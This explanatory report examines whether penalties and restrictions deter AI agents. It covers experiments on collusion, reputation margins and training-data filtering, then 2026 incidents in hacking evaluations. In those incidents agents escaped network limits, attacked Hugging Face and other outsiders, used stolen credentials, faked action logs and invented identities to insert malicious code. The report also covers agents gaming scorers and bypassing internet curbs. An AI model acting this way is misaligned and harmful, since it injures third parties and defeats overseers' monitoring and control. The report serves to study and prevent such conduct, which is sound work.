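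The fines could easily exceed the gain. In a hypothetical example, a firm earns 600 per round by competing and 1,000 by colluding, a gain of 400. The lowest fine would be 350, slightly too little to deter collusion even if detection were certain. The next would be 750, which is enough if the program detects at least 53 percent of violations, and the highest would be enough at 40 percent. This experiment is therefore evidence about offenders who can be deterred.

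It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from fear of the fines. The program imposed 427 fines in 90 runs, nearly five per run, so many firms changed their behaviour only after punishment. Suspension happened just 12 times and can't explain much. But firms in the program also received notices every round saying whether they were under review and how to return to good standing, while firms under the written ban did not. A version with the same notices and no fines would have shown how much the guidance achieved alone. The program also measured collusion partly by the market statistics the researchers used to judge the results, so some firms may have learned to satisfy the measure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could exploit the program's fixed thresholds.

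*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) examines a different penalty, the loss of a merchant's reputation in a simulated marketplace. Customers complain about many lies but also, by mistake, about some honest sales. The reputation rule therefore tolerates slightly more complaints than honest merchants would normally receive, which leaves room for a careful liar. Write *u* for the probability that a lie leads to a complaint, *v* for the probability that an honest sale does, and *m* for the extra margin that the rule tolerates. A merchant who lies in a share *f* of sales escapes any penalty if

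*fu* + (1 − *f*)*v* ≤ *v*(1 + *m*), which gives *f* ≤ *mv*/(*u* − *v*).

Suppose 5 percent of honest sales lead to complaints and the margin is 50 percent. If customers complain about 90 percent of lies, the merchant can safely lie in about 3 percent of sales. If they complain about only 30 percent, the safe share rises to 10 percent. In the paper's own calculation, when detection drops to 30 percent, the measure of consumer harm rises from 0.023 to 0.088.

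Real language models did worse than this ideal liar. When told to exploit the margin, they lied at rates of 47 to 77 percent, ruined their reputations and still caused harm of 0.24 to 0.35. A penalty that limits the damage from an agent that calculates well may be less effective against one that can't tell where the margin ends.

In another experiment, the option to punish did not make language models more cooperative. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one helps the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. In the final round, people contributed about 12 more tokens when they could punish one another, while the models contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 fewer. The punishment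 a model received in one round also had almost no relation to the punishment it gave in the next. Penalties may have worked on the simulated firms but not in this game because the firms received official notices stating what to change.

Agents may also avoid a penalty by choosing where to operate. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which models could join a group that punished free-riders or one that did not. GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while models trained for reasoning joined the group without punishment and exploited it.

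### Penalties during training

Training can remove profitable misconduct from simple programs. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues in which competing online platforms set prices using Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates how much each action will earn and corrects the estimate after every round. Without intervention, the programs learned to keep prices high together. Chica and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the learning signal whenever a platform's price exceeded the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and large penalties nearly eliminated it. But the programs learned about the penalty only by receiving it, so the study does not show how they would respond to a threat.

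*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tests whether the size of a training penalty matters more than how often it applies. The models learned from a reward model, a second system that scores their answers, and they could exploit its mistakes to score higher. The researchers audited some answers and subtracted a fine, keeping the expected fine at 1, which could mean a 20 percent chance of a fine of 5 or a 2 percent chance of a fine of 50. Frequent, small fines worked better than rare, large ones. For each tenfold increase in the probability of an audit, the trained model's win rate with an automated judge rose by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 6.5.

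This resembles the finding that certainty deters people more than severity does, but the cause appears to be different. Unless the training procedure rescales the scores, a rare and very large fine produces an extreme correction, so a few unlucky answers dominate what the model learns. This effect comes from how training uses the scores and is not evidence of how a trained model would respond to a threatened audit. The researchers also aimed audits at suspicious answers, and the model did not learn to avoid them on a large scale.

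Other evidence is less encouraging. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that penalising visible signs of misconduct during training can hide the misconduct without ending it.

### Fictional gains and recognised tests

None of these models stood to gain anything large. A researcher could change the saving on toner from $2,400 to $2.4 billion, but the model would lose nothing by giving up either. The experiments therefore can't show what an agent would do if a single offence let it achieve most of what its training had led it to pursue. A model that obeys a purchasing rule without any threat of a fine might not obey in that situation.

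Models may also recognise that they are being tested. A model that does might behave better than it would in real use, or might break a rule because it has inferred that nobody will be hurt. Okamoto and colleagues set their experiment in an imitation of the office chat program Slack to make recognition less likely, but a realistic setting can't rule it out.

*Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* reuses the insider-trading simulation and finds that trivial changes in presentation also lead to very different decisions. If rewording a sentence changes a model's decisions as much as doubling a fine, an experiment with one set of prompts can't establish how strongly the model responds to penalties in general.

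### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Experiments that remove a capability avoid some of these problems, because they measure what a model can do instead of what it chooses to do. Most safeguards train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves its dangerous knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from acquiring that knowledge. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological weapons.

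The researchers first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. Their strictest filter removed all of these, 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder filter, a second program examined the flagged documents from the final stage and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

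To measure what filtering had removed, O'Brien and colleagues asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The unfiltered model answered about half correctly, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. But always choosing the longest answer would score 46 percent, so the researchers also used stricter versions of the test. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. They kept slightly more ability on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

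The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, reading and common sense. The researchers also tested school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genomics because both overlap heavily with the dangerous material. The results are therefore little help in estimating how much less useful a filtered model would be to a vaccine researcher.

The removal lasted much longer than earlier safeguards, which people could usually undo with a few hundred steps of further training. Filtering still limited what the models relearned after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. Further training on unrelated articles did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous topics.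 However, the longest attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a determined group could use far more computing power.

Filtering did not stop the models from doing well on the dangerous questions when they were given a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage. Training on deliberately false biology did not help, and in some cases it increased the models' scores.

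Filtering training data partly disables a model, but it works only for dangers the developer identified before training. The test also covered only factual questions and a fairly small model. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

### Restricting tools and access

An agent built on a filtered model could use a search engine to find the information the model lacks, so keeping it ignorant also requires limiting what it can look up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a model on its own computers could give only trusted users access to a database of the sensitive material. Those users would still benefit from the material, and the company could withdraw access without retraining the model.

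Idowu and colleagues list similar restrictions for agents that collude, such as closing their communication channels, removing shared memory or withdrawing particular tools. The suspensions in the simulated market went further and stopped all of a firm's production. A suspended firm could not collude, but its rival was left with both markets. The firm regained its full capacity when the suspension ended. With only 12 suspensions in 90 runs, the experiment does not show whether they prevented more harm than they caused.

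*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an earlier simulation in which several layers of control reduced the risk of an incident more than any single control. The simulation modelled the controls, not the behaviour of real AI agents, so its result depends on its designers' assumptions about how each control would fail.

If the company's ordering software in the purchasing experiment rejected uncertified vendors only for purchases over $1,000, the agent could not break the rule in a single order, however urgent the deadline, but could still use every option the rule allowed. Rejecting those vendors for every purchase would make the company pay nearly twice as much for small orders that the rule did not cover. With the narrower restriction, however, an agent trying to save money could split the $2,800 order into three orders of about $933 and still buy from the cheapest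 vendor, unless the software added related orders together.

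## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about penalties and restrictions

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people during tests of the agents' hacking skills by developers and a government institute, though nobody had told them to attack outsiders. The agents had little to gain beyond completing a task, like the simulated firms and purchasing assistants in earlier experiments, but this time other people suffered real losses.

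### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Between the 11th and 13th, agents from these tests broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

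The agents stood to gain a passing score. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes them as looking for solutions to the exercises. METR concludes that they were mostly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to generate the correct flags, but their instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any method other than the intended one. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify them. But OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

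The agents had no direct internet access, but they got online by exploiting weaknesses in an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI ran the agents without the filters that block hacking in its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. No system was monitoring the agents' reasoning.

Hugging Face bore most of the loss outside OpenAI. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused accounts or software belonging to customers of two other companies.

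OpenAI's staff had a chance to prevent this. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A week later, the agents overloaded the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It did not connect its agents with the intrusion until 20 July, when it blocked ExploitGym and began cutting off network access. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

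### When honest work also fails

The closest thing to a penalty in these tests was the rule that an agent that cheated would fail. This was a weak penalty for an agent with an impossible task, because the agent would also fail if it worked honestly. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the exercises discussed on the message board.

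As a simplified example, suppose a pass is worth 10 to an agent and a failure is worth 0, whether the agent fails honestly or is caught cheating. If the agent has a 60 percent chance of solving the task honestly, the expected value of trying is 6. The expected value of cheating is 10 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of detection, so a detection rate of 40 percent removes the advantage of cheating. If the agent has no chance of solving the task honestly, cheating has the higher expected value at any detection rate below 100 percent.

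The designer could change this by scoring detected cheating lower than honest failure. If a detected cheat scored −10, a detection rate of 50 percent would be enough to deter cheating. Awarding 5 points for correctly reporting that a task is impossible would have the same effect without a harsher penalty. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI now rewards agents for stopping safely.

Many of the agents responded to the expected disqualification by trying to hide evidence. METR found that at least 20 percent of those in its sample showed clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7 percent successfully faked some entries, though only in small tests. Other agents had already seen a flag they were not supposed to have, and expected to fail whatever they did next. Some agents on the board recruited these agents for risky experiments, arguing that they had no score left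 to lose. Bentham's marginal deterrence is meant to avoid this problem.

This account assumes the agents valued the score, which their reasoning suggests but cannot prove. Some agents declined to take part even though nobody threatened them, including one quoted by Lemieux and Abouzeid that called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in.

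### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic disclosed four incidents from hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid's summary of Anthropic's reports, the prompts stated that the Claude models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts did not state which systems the models were allowed to attack, and the filters used in Anthropic's products were off.

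In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It did this to complete the exercise, and it harmed the owners of the systems it reached.

An internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was real, but it treated being able to reach the company as permission to attack. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with clearer signs that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often. Newer models acted harmfully in about 30 percent of repeated runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Despite this large improvement, connecting such a model to the internet and relying on its restraint would still be reckless.

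Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to the test setup, partly because the models' reasoning included the claim that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that this reasoning was biased towards an explanation that let the models continue. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

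### The UK AI Security Institute's test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at a hacking challenge by seven models. In 10 of these attempts, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single attempt. That implies unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 attempts and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

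The agents were trying to solve the challenge, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led them to think that no permitted solution existed. Agents in other runs acted the same way with correct instructions. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, and it had no monitoring designed to stop an agent during a run.

In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the volunteer in charge to accept it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, although the agent's targets spent time dealing with it.

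AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. It also disabled internal access to the most capable models. It is now adding narrower network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks have a permitted solution.

### What each response changed

Developers and AISI mostly responded by taking away access or opportunities.

| Response | What it changes | Type |
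|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shut down and locked away the research model | Nobody can run the model | Complete incapacitation |
| OpenAI isolated tests and cut internet access | Agents can reach fewer systems | Partial disabling |
| OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training | Some models cannot act or develop further in training during the pause | Temporary incapacitation |
| OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions | Most users cannot obtain its full hacking ability | Partial disabling |
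| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's public release | The public cannot use the model | Partial incapacitation |
| OpenAI changed its training rewards | Models become less inclined to cheat, if training succeeds | Change in disposition |

None of these responses threatened an agent with a penalty. The new training rewards change the model itself. Shutting down the research model could deter later models only if they knew about it and their training had given them a reason to avoid being shut down.

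Monitoring can support either deterrence or incapacitation. OpenAI now has systems that read agents' reasoning and alert staff, who are expected to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes. Monitoring would deter an agent only if the agent expected to be monitored and had something to lose, but a pause stops the agent in either case.

OpenAI restricted its newer models in stages. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in training to prepare models for release, and a hold until 28 August on the company's largest planned training run. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would have its full hacking functions.

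Later in September, an agent in a training run got around an internet restriction and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and operation of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

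Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a release protects the public from misuse and mistakes by users, but the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. A dangerous model therefore also needs restrictions inside the company.

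### Testing theories of crime against the incidents

Lemieux and Abouzeid asked which theories of human crime match this record. They coded 18 incidents made public between February and September 2026, using developers' disclosures, government reports, independent investigations, research studies and victims' accounts. They excluded cases known only from the press and cases in which a person had directed the misuse. Each researcher coded every incident independently, and then they settled their disagreements. They gave one rating for their confidence that an AI agent had acted and another for their confidence in any explanation of why it had done so.

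They then compared the incidents with 11 families of theory and rated each idea as a fit, a partial fit or a breakdown. They found nothing in the record that matched classical deterrence, which requires an offender to anticipate a sanction. They rated the idea that it matters whether offenders think they are being watched as a partial fit, because Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

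Theories about opportunity fitted the incidents better. According to routine activity theory, which the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Later versions add a handler, who controls the offender, and a place manager, who controls the setting. At OpenAI, the handler was missing because nothing monitored the agents' reasoning, and the place manager failed because the package service gave the agents a route out. Hugging Face had a guardian in its security system, which detected signs of the attack but did not alert the right staff.

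The theory transfers easily to AI agents, whose motives are uncertain, because it does not depend on what the offender wants. This also makes it hard to contradict. Every incident in the sample involves an agent departing from a rule, so anyone looking for a missing or ineffective guardian will usually find one. Lemieux and Abouzeid claim only that the theory and the record have the same structure, not that a lack of guardians caused the incidents. They acknowledge that technical explanations, such as faulty scoring, account for much of the same evidence.

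Their conclusion about classical deterrence is also slightly too strong. The ExploitGym agents anticipated disqualification, and the threat led them to go to great lengths to disguise their cheating. This resembles what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, where a threat changes how people offend without stopping them. But disqualification was a poor test of deterrence because many of the agents expected to fail anyway. None of the incidents shows what an agent would do if it faced a penalty worse than honest failure.

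### Restrictions that held and restrictions that failed

After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's commercial products. This change often takes little effort. But the instructions only tell a model to stay within bounds and do not prevent it from leaving them, so the lower rate is not evidence that a barrier held.

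Even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack. If it had applied equally to all 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and it took just one agent to find the Hugging Face credentials and share them with the others. The effect on the group could have been larger or smaller, since most agents joined after finding others already at work.

Cutting agents off directly stopped them. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, and activity fell sharply. METR could not establish why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, some of which noticed that their credentials no longer worked, but the agents had already taken the data.

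After losing one route, agents often found another. OpenAI brought its rebuilt package service online early on 6 July, and agents were using it as a message board again by the afternoon of 8 July, less than three days later. Lemieux and Abouzeid give the gap as four days, which is the time since the service failed. The new board used a different feature of the service because OpenAI had removed the shared credentials the old one relied on.

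This is displacement if the offender is the model, and replacement if each run counts as a separate offender. The distinction matters for prevention because ending every current run would not have stopped the next batch. OpenAI says the new agents came from a model that had trained while the earlier board existed.

Agents can also leave behind tools that later agents use. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier attackers had stored, and used them to regain control of the package service. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents used them. An effective shutdown therefore has to stop the agents and remove what they have built or stolen.

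### The costs of restriction

The safeguards were left out for research reasons. A hacking test with all the filters on would measure the filters as well as the model, and the developer might not learn what the model can do without them. AISI allowed internet access partly because agents needed to download tools. Much of this research can still be done with better isolation, for example by supplying approved tools inside the test, but that isolation takes work to build and maintain.

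Restrictions also hindered the investigation into the incident. METR's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the attackers' records, but its hacking filters interfered until OpenAI disabled them. The researchers could not query the main research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. This prevented further misuse of the model, but also experiments that might have explained its behaviour.

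Delaying a product also gives competitors time to catch up. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still paused some of its training that summer, so competition does not rule out short pauses limited to the riskiest work. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate the pace of development, which would make slowing down less of a disadvantage for any one company.

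A developer may also reject a restriction that benefits society, because much of the harm it prevents would fall on others. Suppose a restriction costs the developer 10 and prevents expected harm of 30, of which only 6 would fall on the developer. The incapacitation condition holds, but the developer would lose 4 by imposing the restriction. If it also lost customers worth 5 to rivals during the delay, its total loss would be 9. Expected fines or damages of more than 9 would then make the restriction worthwhile for the developer, even if no penalty could influence the agent. Official inquiries and fines therefore matter here mainly because they can lead developers to restrict their agents.

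### What disclosed failures leave out

Lemieux and Abouzeid chose incidents in which something had gone wrong and somebody had published it, so their sample cannot show how often restrictions succeed. Successful restrictions rarely make the news, because when a barrier stops an agent from reaching the internet, the developer has no victim to notify and may not record the attempt.

Undetected failures bias the record in the other direction. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 percent of samples in the training runs behind two of the cases, and Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Outside investigators also depend on the developer for access. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and could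 remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted.

AISI, unusually, published its total number of runs. The internet was also open in the 112 uneventful runs, so they show how often agents stayed within scope without a barrier, not how well restriction works. Measuring how well a barrier works requires a count of the attempts it blocked. OpenAI's timeline includes a few blocked attempts, such as three failed attempts to reach outside websites through the rebuilt package service on 6 July, two days before agents succeeded.

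A barrier that stops almost every attempt can still be inadequate for a large group of agents. Suppose it stops 99.9 percent of independent attempts. One agent making one attempt would almost certainly fail, but over 1,000 attempts the chance of at least one success is 63 percent. If the agents can share what they learn, one success may be enough for all of them.
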